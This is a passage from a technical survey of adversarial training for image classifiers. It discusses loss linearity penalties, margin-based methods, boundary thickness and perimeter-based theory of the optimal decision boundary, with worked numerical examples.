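| Training | Unaltered images | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
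| Adversarial | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training is 2.5 percentage points ahead of LLR under the weak attack but 2.3 points behind under the strongest, which tries each wrong class in turn. This is consistent with LLR producing a nearly linear loss, on which stronger attacks are only slightly more effective than weak ones.

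On ImageNet with a budget of 4 levels, LLR reached 47.0% and adversarial training 39.7%, and LLR took 7 hours to train instead of 36. Both percentages come from 1,000 images and a less thorough attack, because trying all 1,000 classes would have taken days. At a budget of 16 levels the advantage disappeared, with both methods below 7% and LLR much less accurate on unaltered images.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses the same measure of non-linearity to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness that can happen when training uses attacks that take little compute.

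### How a flat loss can hide a nearby boundary

A penalty can also make a network look robust by leaving attacks without a useful gradient. The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 has a score of 5 and a margin of 1 at the point (2, 1). Multiplying w and b by 100 leaves the boundary in place but raises the score to 500. The probability of the correct class is then so close to 1 that a computer may round the loss gradient to zero, both at the point and a short step away. CURE's penalty would then be zero too. An attack that starts at the point and follows this gradient would not move, although a change of length 1 still reaches the boundary.

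LLR's penalty should be large here if the budget is above 1, because the loss jumps just past the boundary. But the search for the worst δ also follows gradients, so it might miss the jump. When the loss is jagged instead, the gradient exists but points in unhelpful directions, as in the networks trained with one or two attack steps.

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, explain why smoothing alone is not enough. For small budgets, the loss that adversarial training minimises is approximately

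L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖

where the norm of the gradient depends on the norm of the budget. The first term puts the boundary in the right place between the classes, and the second makes the loss change slowly around the images. They note that defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities, also smooths the classifier but is well known to fail against attacks.

A proper test of a claimed defence needs attacks that do not all depend on the same gradient. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes. One of these uses a ratio of score differences as its loss, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by 100. The third looks for the smallest change that makes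 the network misclassify the image, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein tested 49 models from published defences. Only the LLR model's accuracy did not fall below the published figure, going from 52.81% to 52.84%. CURE's WideResNet fell from 41.4% to 38.5%, about the same drop as Mądry and colleagues' original adversarially trained network, which fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. Several other defences lost more than 20 points, and one fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. The robustness that CURE and LLR produce is therefore unlikely to come from hidden gradients.

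### Maximising the margin

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes max-margin adversarial training, which directly increases the margin, the distance from a training image to the decision boundary. For each correctly classified image, the program runs an attack, then uses bisection along the attack's direction to find a point on the boundary. It lowers the loss at that point, which moves the point to the correct side and pushes the boundary away from the image. If the point is the nearest one on the boundary, a small enough update is guaranteed to increase the margin. Images whose margin already exceeds a chosen limit are left out of this part of the loss.

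Adversarial training, by contrast, uses the same budget for every image. Ding and colleagues prove that if the budget is smaller than an image's margin, an update that lowers the worst loss raises a lower bound on the margin. If the budget is larger, the update raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink.

For example, suppose an image is at 0 on a line, and at distance δ to its right, the rival class's score minus the correct class's score is δ − 0.3. The boundary is at 0.3, and the largest difference within a budget of 1 is 0.7. An update that changes the difference to 0.5(δ − 0.2) lowers that largest value to 0.4, which is progress for adversarial training, but it also moves the boundary closer to the image, from 0.3 to 0.2. The distance at which the difference reaches 0.7, which is the upper bound that the theorem describes, grows from 1 to 1.6.

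Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After adversarial training with a Euclidean budget of 2.5, five times the usual one, 37.8% of margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA. These shares probably include misclassified images, whose margins they define as zero. Adversarial training enlarged the margins of easy images, some beyond 2.5, but left many hard images almost on the boundary.

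Their theory also predicts that a large fixed budget is harmful early in training, when most margins are small. With a fixed budget of 24 levels per pixel, the adversarially trained network was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. When the budget grew from zero over 50 epochs, the network reached 58.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.1% under attacks of 8 levels.

MMA's advantage in robust accuracy disappeared under stronger attacks. Ding and colleagues reported 47.18% at 8 levels, slightly more than the 46.47% of their adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, MMA's accuracy fell to 41.44%, below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' original network. The MMA network trained for Euclidean changes lost only 0.09 points at a budget of 0.5. One possible reason for the weakness at 8 levels is that the attack used in training often missed the nearest boundary point.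 Ding and colleagues had noticed that training on boundary points alone flattened the loss so much that their attack worked less well, and they added the ordinary loss to make it steeper.

### The speed of the boundary

Each training update is computed from many images at once, so a change that helps one image can harm another. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured this by defining the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which its margin grows during training. Let φ be the score of the correct class minus the highest rival score, and let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to the image. If the weights θ change at the rate θ′, the speed is

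s = (∇_θ φ · θ′) / ‖∇_x φ‖

with both gradients taken at x̂. The numerator is how fast φ rises at x̂. Dividing by the steepness of φ in the input space turns this into a distance. For budgets in the maximum norm, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

We can check the formula on the linear classifier, where the margin at (2, 1) is 1. If b rises at a rate of 1, φ rises at a rate of 1 everywhere. The length of w is 5, so the boundary moves at a speed of 0.2. When b has risen from −5 to −4, the score at (2, 1) is 6 and the margin is 6/5 = 1.2, which matches the formula.

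Xu and colleagues applied one update of adversarial training to each of two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one from standard training and the other from adversarial training. Among the images in the batch with margins below the budget of 8 levels, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% of them in the network from standard training and 29.4% in the other, even though the update was computed on these same images. Later updates may reverse this movement, so these margins do not necessarily shrink over the whole of training.

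DyART (dynamics-aware robust training) adds a penalty of exp(−αR)/α for each image with margin R below a cut-off. The penalty falls most steeply when R is small, so training pushes hardest to increase the smallest margins. To find nearby boundary points with less computation, DyART replaces the highest rival score with a smooth approximation that combines all rivals. The resulting margin is slightly smaller than the true one, so training does not overestimate the margin. In the network from standard training, among images with margins below 4 levels, DyART reduced the share with an approaching boundary from 29.2% to 15.3%.

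The exponential itself may contribute little to the preference for small margins. With the published CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and a cut-off of 16/255, the push on an image at the cut-off is still 83% as strong as the push on an image at the boundary, so most of the preference would come from the cut-off.

Xu and colleagues tested all their networks with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28 reached these accuracies:

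| Training | Unaltered images | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.7% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| GAIRAT | 86.6% | 64.6% | 38.2% | 7.6% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 20.8% |

GAIRAT is also designed to protect vulnerable images, but it judges vulnerability by how few attack steps change the predicted class, which is an unreliable measure of distance to the boundary. Its poor result suggests that concentrating on the wrong images can do harm. DyART improves on adversarial training by only 1.5 points for a budget of 8 levels. With additional artificially generated training images, it reached 63.89%, well below the 75.28% of the best network in Bunzel's survey.

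### Margins that are too large

Adversarial training can also move the boundary too far. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that it increases the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, which lowers accuracy. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are 4 units apart. If training pushes the boundary to 3 units from the cat, the dog has a margin of at most 1 unit, and new dog pictures that look slightly more like the cat are classified as cats.

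Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training, adds examples that lie farther out in an attack direction and are deliberately given another class's label. Such an example would stop the boundary from retreating past it. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in accuracy without a loss of robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) gives the same diagnosis and also aims for moderate margins. These findings are compatible with those of Ding and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network had some margins larger than its perturbation budget and many close to zero. A larger average margin is therefore a poor goal if the increase comes from images that were already safe.

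### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measure that depends on the network's confidence as well as the boundary's position. Take a path from an input x_r, which the network assigns to class i, to an input x_s, which it assigns to class j. Let g be the probability of class i minus that of class j. The boundary thickness is the expected length of the part of the path where g lies between two chosen values α and β:

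Θ = E [ ‖x_r − x_s‖ × (share of the path where α < g < β) ]

In the experiments, x_r is a training image and x_s is an adversarial example made from that image to target a random class, with α = 0 and β = 0.75.

The ordinary margin is the special case of thickness in which α = 0, β = 1, and the path ends at the nearest boundary point instead of at an adversarial example. The value of g is then between 0 and 1 along the whole path, so the thickness is the path's length, which is the margin.

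With β = 0.75, the thickness also depends on the scale of the scores. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), g reaches 0.75 at a score of 1.95, where the correct class has a probability of 0.875. Dividing that score by the length of w, which is 5, gives a thickness of 0.39. Halving w and b doubles the thickness to 0.78 without moving the boundary.

Yang and colleagues compared several ways of training networks on CIFAR-10. Mixup, which trains on pairs of images blended together, with their labels blended in the same proportion, gave thicker boundaries than ordinary training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Training without weight decay gave the thinnest boundaries. Accuracy on images corrupted by blur, noise and similar defects followed the same order.

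In adversarial training, they then varied the initial learning rate, two kinds of weight penalty, early stopping, and cutout, which blanks out part of each image. All five changes could thicken the boundary, and networks with thicker boundaries had a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. An estimate of the average margin did not separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones, but it measured distance only along an attack's direction, so it may have missed differences in the true margin. Each of the five changes also affects more than thickness, so the correlation does not show what caused the improvement.

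Noisy mixup is closer to a direct test. It sometimes replaces one of the two blended images with pure noise, which belongs to an additional class called "none". This thickened the boundary further and changed the accuracy of a ResNet-18 as follows:

| CIFAR-10 test | Mixup | Noisy mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Corrupted images | 78.5% | 83.6% |
| Attack computed on another network | 46.3% | 78.0% |
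| 20-step attack, 4 levels | 6.3% | 25.7% |
| 20-step attack, 8 levels | 2.0% | 11.7% |

The improvement on corrupted images is useful, but 11.7% is far below the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Other defences passed tests like the 20-step gradient attack before AutoAttack broke them. Training on noise could also have improved the results even if boundary thickness had no effect.

### Which property has the best causal support?

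The evidence is strongest for keeping the loss close to linear within the perturbation budget. Two groups used different penalties to reduce the loss's curvature, and their networks remained robust under AutoAttack. In the two-step comparison, penalising non-linearity raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 44.5%.

The evidence for flattening the boundary itself is weaker, because both penalties act on the loss and neither group measured the boundary's principal curvatures afterwards. A flat boundary can also lie very close to an image, as it does for the linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights. Flattening therefore helps only if it also increases the margins. One could test this by penalising the shape operator at nearby boundary points, leaving the steepness of the loss alone, and checking whether the margins grow.

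An image's distance from the decision boundary determines, by definition, how robust the network is on that image. But in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, methods that train on this distance directly scored between nine points worse and 1.5 points better than adversarial training. It is hard to find the nearest boundary point and then move the boundary away from one image without bringing it closer to another. The evidence that boundary thickness causes robustness is the weakest, since rescaling the network's scores can change the thickness without changing which attacks succeed.

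## What does mathematical theory say about the boundary that adversarial training seeks?

The boundary of a trained network depends on its architecture, the attack and the optimiser as well as on the training objective. Several mathematicians have studied the objective alone by ignoring the network and asking which decision region would be best under attack if every region were allowed. For two classes, the attacker has the same effect as a penalty on the size of the boundary that is highest where inputs are common.

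### Splitting the risk under attack

Let A be the region where the classifier predicts class 1, with class 0 predicted everywhere else. Let ρ₀(x) be the density of class-0 inputs at x multiplied by that class's share of the data, let ρ₁(x) be the same quantity for class 1, and let ρ = ρ₀ + ρ₁. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the ordinary risk is the class-0 mass inside A plus the class-1 mass outside it. The Bayes classifier minimises this risk by predicting class 1 wherever ρ₁ is larger than ρ₀.

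Now let an attacker move each input by less than ε. An input counts as an error if the classifier already gets it wrong, or if the classifier gets it right but the other region begins less than ε away. No input falls into both groups, so the adversarial risk is the sum of

- the ordinary risk,
- the class-0 mass outside A but within ε of it, and
- the class-1 mass inside A but within ε of its outside.

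The last two terms measure a band around the boundary. On each side, they count only the inputs that the classifier labels correctly, because the ordinary risk already includes the others. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, divide the mass in the band by ε and call the result a nonlocal perimeter, Per_ε(A). This gives

adversarial risk = ordinary risk + ε Per_ε(A)

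The identity holds exactly for every budget and every norm. The perimeter is nonlocal because it depends on the data within a distance ε of the boundary.

### From a band to a perimeter

When ε is small and the boundary is smooth, the band has thickness ε on each side, so a small patch of boundary with area a contributes about εaρ₀ on the outside and εaρ₁ on the inside. Dividing by ε and adding up the patches gives the integral of ρ₀ + ρ₁ = ρ over the boundary. The penalty is then the boundary's area weighted by the density of inputs, and it doesn't depend on the labels.

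To check this for a disc of radius r, suppose the inputs have density 1 and each class makes up half of them everywhere. The strip of width ε just outside the disc has area 2πrε + πε², and the one just inside its edge has area 2πrε − πε². Half of each area counts, so the total divided by ε is 2πr, the circumference.

This argument holds for one fixed region, but the best region changes with ε and might become more irregular as ε shrinks. Bungert and Stinson (2022) prove a stronger form of convergence in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*. It ensures that if minimisers of the nonlocal problem converge as ε shrinks, their limit minimises the limiting problem. The proof assumes a bounded domain on which the total density ρ stays above some positive value. Under further conditions, they deduce that adversarial training selects the Bayes classifier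 with the smallest weighted perimeter as the budget ε goes to zero. This selection matters when both classes are equally common throughout an area, because moving the boundary within that area doesn't change the ordinary risk.

The weight differs from ρ where the class densities jump. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs lie on a line with density 1, with class 1 on the left half and class 0 on the right half. A boundary at the jump has a perimeter of 2, with 1 from each side. If the boundary moves right by slightly more than ε, the strip on its left contains only class-0 inputs, which are already misclassified, so the perimeter falls to 1. This shift can shrink to zero with ε, so the limiting weight at the jump is 1.

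The norm of the attack also affects the penalty. For a budget in the maximum norm, the strip's thickness is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the boundary's unit normal. The thickness is ε for a boundary perpendicular to a single pixel axis, and about 55ε for a boundary in CIFAR-10 space whose normal points equally along all 3,072 axes. Training against attacks of this kind therefore favours boundaries that depend on few pixels at any one place.

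### How smooth the best boundary is

The adversarial risk equals the class-0 mass inside A enlarged by ε plus the class-1 mass outside A shrunk by ε. Filling every crevice in A that is too narrow for a ball of radius ε leaves the enlarged set unchanged and can only expand the shrunk set, so it cannot raise the risk. Cutting off every needle of A that is too thin to contain such a ball cannot raise the risk either, because it leaves the shrunk set unchanged and can only reduce the enlarged set.

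Bungert and colleagues use these two operations to prove that, for Euclidean attacks and any positive budget, at least one best region has a smooth boundary. Smooth here means that the boundary has a normal direction at every point, and that the normal turns by at most a constant times s^(1/3) between nearby points a distance s apart. The result holds even when the data are a finite set of points and the Bayes classifier has a very irregular boundary.

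Other optimal regions may still be jagged. Suppose the data consist of four points at (±ε, ±ε), with diagonally opposite points in the same class. Any region that contains the balls of radius ε around the points of one class and avoids those around the other class has zero adversarial risk, and its boundary can take any shape outside the four balls. The same holds for any training set in which inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart, so the objective does not force the boundary to be smooth for such data.

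### A disc that shrinks or disappears

A simple example shows how the penalty acts on a curved boundary. Inputs have uniform density 1 over a plane, and class 1 has probability 0.9 on one side of an interface and 0.1 on the other.

If the interface is a straight line, the classifier's boundary can move slightly without changing the total error. Shifting it by a small distance δ towards the class-0 side adds errors at the outer edge of the band, where 90% of the inputs are class 0, and removes errors at the inner edge, where 90% of the inputs are class 1. These changes cancel exactly as long as the total shift is no more than ε.

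Suppose the interface is a circle of radius R, and the classifier assigns class 1 to a disc of radius r with the same centre. The classifier's adversarial risk is the class-0 mass within r + ε of the centre plus the class-1 mass beyond r − ε.

1. If r is between R − ε and R + ε, enlarging the disc by a small δ adds 0.9 × 2π(r + ε)δ errors at the outer edge and removes 0.9 × 2π(r − ε)δ at the inner edge. The outer circle is longer, so the risk rises by 3.6πεδ. The disc should shrink.
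2. If r is below R − ε, the outer edge lies inside the true circle, where only 10% of inputs are class 0. Enlarging the disc now changes the risk by 2π(ε − 0.8r)δ, which is negative when r is above 1.25ε. The disc should grow.
3. The best disc therefore has radius R − ε, unless it is better to have no disc at all.
4. Leave out the class-1 mass beyond R, which is the same for both options. The disc of radius R − ε has a risk of 0.1πR² + 0.9π(R² − (R − 2ε)²), and having no disc has a risk of 0.9πR². The disc is better if 0.9(R − 2ε)² > 0.1R². Taking square roots gives 3(R − 2ε) > R, or R > 3ε.

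With ε = 1, the risks in units of π are:

| True radius R | Disc of radius R | Disc of radius R − 1 | No disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.0 | 42.4 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 2.5 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

At R = 4, the true circle does worse under attack than having no boundary at all, while the smaller disc does better. No other shape would do better than a disc because, by the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a disc gains less area than any other region of the same area when both grow outwards by the same distance.

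The threshold also depends on the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, the ball is worth keeping if (1 − 2ε/R)^d is above 1/9. For d = 3,072, R must exceed about 2,800ε, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, within the attacker's reach. If the labels were certain instead of 90% likely, a radius just above 2ε would be enough in any dimension. Photographs are not spread uniformly through pixel space, so neither threshold is a prediction for CIFAR-10. The example does show how much the best boundary depends on the distribution of the data.

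### How the boundary moves as the budget grows

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, start from the Bayes classifier and follow the best boundary as ε increases from zero. On a line, with class 1 to the left of a boundary point b, the best position satisfies

ρ₁(b − ε) = ρ₀(b + ε)

since otherwise a small shift would remove more errors than it adds. In their example, the classes are equally common. Class 1 follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class 0 one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier assigns class 1 to the interval from −2.57 to 1.24. With ε = 0.1, solving the condition at each end gives an interval from −2.83 to 1.31. Both ends move to places where inputs are rarer, and the left one moves by 0.26, more than twice the distance the attacker can cover.

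In more dimensions, curvature enters as well. Moving a patch of boundary outwards also moves the outer edge of the band, and if the region bulges there, this edge has a larger area than the patch. The condition for the best boundary at a point x, with ν the normal pointing out of A and κᵢ the principal curvatures, becomes

ρ₁(x − εν) × (1 − εκ₁)(1 − εκ₂)… = ρ₀(x + εν) × (1 + εκ₁)(1 + εκ₂)…

Keeping only terms up to first order in ε gives the speed at which the boundary starts to move outwards, per unit of budget:

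v = − [ ∇ρ·ν + ρ(κ₁ + κ₂ + …) ] / [ (∇ρ₀ − ∇ρ₁)·ν ]

The first term in the numerator moves the boundary towards sparser data. The second pulls back the parts of the region that bulge outwards, which is consistent with the lower curvature that Paiton and colleagues measured after adversarial training. The denominator is large where one class gives way sharply to the other, so the boundary hardly moves there. (García Trillos and Murray print the denominator with the opposite sign in two places, but their derivation gives the sign used here.) The boundary of a classifier that minimises the ordinary risk plus ε times the weighted perimeter initially moves at the same speed.

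Another of their examples tests the formula. Inputs are uniform on a disc of radius 1, and class 0 has a probability equal to the distance from the centre, so the Bayes boundary is a circle of radius 0.5. Its curvature is 2, the density term is zero, and the formula gives v = −1. For ε = 0.05 it predicts a radius of 0.45. The exact condition simplifies to

r = [ 1 + √(1 − 8ε − 16ε²) ] / 4

which gives 0.437. At a budget of about 0.089, comparing total risks shows that having no class-1 region becomes better than any such disc, although the best disc would still have a radius of 0.35. A region can therefore vanish suddenly, and the evolution equation does not track such changes.

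García Trillos and Murray prove under mild assumptions that, in one dimension, their equation gives the best classifier for all small enough budgets. Their proof for higher dimensions assumes that the equation has a smooth solution, and they leave open whether one exists.

### A modified scheme that follows mean curvature flow

Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, go beyond small budgets by changing the training problem. The original problem is to find one region that minimises the ordinary risk plus ε Per_ε. Their scheme starts with the Bayes classifier A₀ and then repeatedly finds a new region A_(k+1) that minimises

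∫ (distance from x to the boundary of A_k)/ε × ρ(x) dx, over all x where A and A_k disagree, + Per_ε(A)

There are three changes:

- The scheme solves a sequence of problems instead of one.
- From the first step on, the error term counts disagreements with the previous classifier instead of with the true labels.
- Each disagreement has a weight equal to its distance from the previous boundary divided by ε.

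If several regions are equally good, an extra rule selects one of them.

The distance weight is needed to keep the boundary moving when ε is small. Suppose the density is uniform and the boundary moves inwards by a small distance s at a point where its principal curvatures add up to H. This reduces the perimeter by about sH per unit of boundary area. Without the distance weight, the penalty for disagreements would be s/ε, which is more than sH whenever ε is below 1/H, so the boundary would never move. Bungert, Laux and Stinson note that the scheme without the weight does stagnate if the first region is smooth and ε is small. With the weight, the penalty is s²/(2ε), and the best step is s = εH. If each step counts as a time of ε, the boundary moves at speed H.

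With a varying density, the inward speed is H plus the slope of log ρ in the outward direction. This is a weighted version of the mean curvature flow that repeated blurring and thresholding approximates. By the theorem, the scheme's regions converge to this flow as ε goes to zero, and the largest distance between the scheme's boundary and the flow's boundary shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes smooth densities on a bounded convex domain and a Bayes region with a smooth boundary that stays away from the domain's edge. It applies only before the flow first develops a singularity, for example when a region pinches in two or vanishes.

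In the evolution equation, the denominator holds the boundary in place where the labels change sharply. The limiting flow has no such term, because after the first step the scheme compares each region only with the previous one. With uniform density, a disc of radius R₀ shrinks to radius √(R₀² − 2t) at time t and eventually vanishes, even if every input inside it certainly belongs to class 1. Ordinary adversarial training would keep such a disc as long as the budget is below half its radius. The theorem therefore supports the idea that an adversary shortens the boundary, but it does not describe the boundary that ordinary adversarial training reaches.

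### Finite budgets, finite data and more classes

These results assume two classes and known distributions, and they allow every measurable region as a classifier. Most also concern the limit of small budgets. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, instead prove bounds for budgets ε up to 1. Within any bounded part of the space, the best region under attack lies within a constant times ε of the Bayes region if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. Their bounds assume that the difference between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

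A rough calculation in the plane shows where the square root comes from. Cutting off a corner to a depth D shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to D, which lowers the adversarial risk by about εD. The cut also mislabels an area of about D², in which the class densities differ by about D, and this raises the risk by about D³. Cutting deeper therefore lowers the total risk until D reaches about √ε.

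An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the dimension of the data, and is useless for images. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and the exponent is 1/3,074, so even ε = 0.01 gives 0.998. The exponents in the new bounds do not depend on d, but the constants do. For a smooth boundary, the constant grows in proportion to d when the other properties of the data stay fixed, so the bound could still be thousands of times larger than the budget ε.

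Morris and colleagues also prove versions for a finite sample, provided it has at least about ε^(−Cd) data points, with C between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images, d = 3,072, so with C = 2 and ε = 0.5 the required number of points has about 1,850 digits, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies how fast any method can learn from a sample, and how the geometry of the boundary affects that rate. It allows the probability of a class to pass through one half, whereas an earlier bound required this probability to stay a fixed distance from one half everywhere.

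The risk can easily be split in the same way for many classes, because the same two kinds of input count as errors. The finer results are harder to extend. Morris and colleagues point out that three or more regions can meet at a junction, where no boundary is smooth, and they hope their bound for corners will help with these junctions.

### From all regions to networks

A network with a fixed number of weights cannot produce every region. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The training objective is the sum of the average loss on the training set, ε times a version of the nonlocal perimeter that applies to scores instead of regions, and λ times a penalty on the squared weights. It equals ordinary adversarial training only for the 0–1 loss, but is closely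 related to it for other losses.

As the number of training examples n and the number of hidden units m grow, and ε and λ shrink at the same rate, the best networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary risk. Among all such classifiers that networks of this kind can approximate, this one minimizes the sum of the average size of the score's gradient and a measure of how large the weights must be. For attacks in the maximum norm, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so the objective favours gradients with few large entries.

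The budget ε must shrink slowly enough that (log n)^(3/2)/(ε√n) goes to zero as the training set size n grows. Lunk and colleagues suggest ε = n^(−1/3) as one valid choice. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this gives ε = 0.027, but the ratio is still about 5.9, which is not close to zero. The theorem therefore gives no precise guarantee for a training set of this size.

Their experiments on much larger networks agree with the prediction. In an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, adversarial training in the maximum norm lowered the average sum of absolute gradient entries and made more entries nearly zero. A 50-layer network on ImageNet gave the same result. On a second measure of sparsity, neither Euclidean attacks nor a stronger weight penalty had this effect, which suggests that the choice of norm causes it. They measured gradients at the images, so the results are only indirect evidence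 about the direction of the boundary some distance away.

### What gradient descent selects

All of these theorems concern the best, or very nearly the best, solutions of an optimisation problem. Gradient descent, which improves the weights step by step, may be biased towards particular solutions, which matters most when many boundaries have zero risk.

Suppose gradient descent trains a linear classifier with boundary w·x = 0, labels y of +1 or −1, and loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), on images that such a boundary can separate. The loss approaches zero only as w grows without limit. Late in training, the images with the smallest values of y w·x supply almost the whole gradient, and the direction of w approaches the one that maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest training image.

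An attack with a Euclidean budget ε lowers every score by ε‖w‖, which reduces every margin by ε. The same direction of w is still best as long as its smallest margin exceeds ε, so adversarial training ends with the same boundary as standard training. An attack bounded in the maximum norm lowers every score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This amount depends on the direction of w, so the final boundary can change and tends to depend on fewer pixels.

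For ReLU networks, the known results are weaker. Under suitable conditions, the weights approach a stationary point of a related problem, which is to give every training image a score of at least 1 in favour of its class with the smallest possible weights. Small weights do not always produce large margins. Suppose there are n training images, all of length L and perpendicular to one another, with half of them in each class. Two networks with one hidden layer both give every image a score of exactly 1 in favour of its class:

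- The first network is in effect linear, with w equal to the sum of the images, each multiplied by its label, divided by L². Its weight vector has length √n/L, so every margin is L/√n.
- The second has a separate hidden unit for each image xᵢ, which returns 2xᵢ·x/L² − 1 where this is positive and 0 elsewhere. No change shorter than L/2 can bring the score of a training image to zero.

For n = 1,000, the margins are about L/32 in the first network and at least L/2 in the second. But the weight penalty that Lunk and colleagues use, which leaves out the constants added inside the units, is about 63 times larger for the second network. The first has the smallest penalty of any network of this kind that gives every image such a score. A preference for small weights would therefore lead to the boundary much closer to the images. An attack budget between L/32 and L/2 rules out the first network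 but leaves many others, and the perimeter theorems do not determine which of them gradient descent reaches.

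## Does robustness need a simpler boundary or a more complicated one?

Mądry and colleagues argue that robust boundaries must be more complicated, while Paiton and colleagues measured lower curvature in them. The two may not conflict, because "complicated" can refer to how sharply a boundary bends near an image, how many flat pieces it has, how large it is in total, or how big a network must be to produce it. A small example in the plane shows how much the answer can depend on which meaning is used.

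### Many pieces, but flat near the data

In one example, n points lie at horizontal positions 0, 4, 8 and so on, alternating between class A at height 1 and class B at height −1. The horizontal line at height 0 classifies every point correctly with a margin of 1.

Now suppose the classifier must withstand changes of length 1.5. An attacker can then move any point straight onto the horizontal line, and the classifier must still give it the same class. The predicted class must therefore change between each point and the next along the line, n − 1 times in all. A straight piece of boundary can cross the line only once, so a robust boundary needs at least n − 1 straight pieces.

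The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the class of the closest data point, needs exactly that many. Its boundary is a zigzag that crosses the horizontal line at 2, 6, 10 and so on, and turns at heights of 4 and −4. Every data point is 2.24 from the zigzag, which is half the distance to the nearest point of the other class, so no boundary can give all the points a larger margin. The corners are 5 away from the closest data points. Anyone measuring curvature at the boundary points nearest to the data would get zero, just as for the straight line. (Separate vertical lines at 2, 6, 10 and so on would have no bends at all and a margin of 2. Bends are unavoidable only if the boundary is one unbroken line.)

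The zigzag is also 2.24 times as long as the straight line. But the perimeter penalty in the theory of adversarial training depends only on data within the attacker's reach of the boundary. By that measure the zigzag has a perimeter of zero, because no data point lies within 1.5 of it, while every data point lies within 1.5 of the straight line.

The number of pieces is a poor guide to the size of network needed. Two ReLU units can compute |x − c|, which folds the horizontal axis at c and lays one half of the points over the other. Ten such folds bring 1,025 of these points to two positions, one for each class. A network with 20 hidden units can therefore produce a robust boundary with 1,024 pieces. The folding works only because the classes alternate regularly.

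### Tasks where robustness takes a larger classifier

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, use a similar arrangement with irregular labels in d dimensions. They place points on a grid within a flat surface, then shift each one slightly to one side or the other according to its class. The flat surface still separates the classes, but a robust classifier has to reproduce the whole pattern of labels on the grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with d. They prove that for some patterns, a ReLU network misclassifies at least a fixed share of inputs under attack unless its size also grows exponentially. Fitting a finite training set robustly takes far fewer parameters, roughly Nd for N examples, so the exponential growth comes from having to classify new inputs robustly too.

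Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an example in which a robust classifier is easy to compute but cannot be linear. Each input is a list of n entries, all +1 or −1, and each entry matches the label with probability 0.51. The sign of their sum is a good guess at the label. With n = 40,000, the sum averages 800 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 200, so the guess is wrong about once in 30,000 inputs. An attacker who can change every entry by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier fails on at least a fixed share of inputs under such an attack, although the simple sum withstands random noise of the same size. (The proof takes the average agreement per entry to be 0.01. It is 0.02, so the theorem needs a budget above 0.02, not 0.01.)

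Rounding every entry to +1 or −1 before adding defeats the attack. The resulting boundary is made of flat pieces, each perpendicular to one axis, and every input is at least 1 away from all of them. With only 21 entries, there are about 3.9 million pieces. This boundary is a higher-dimensional version of the zigzag, flat near the data and easy to compute despite its many pieces.

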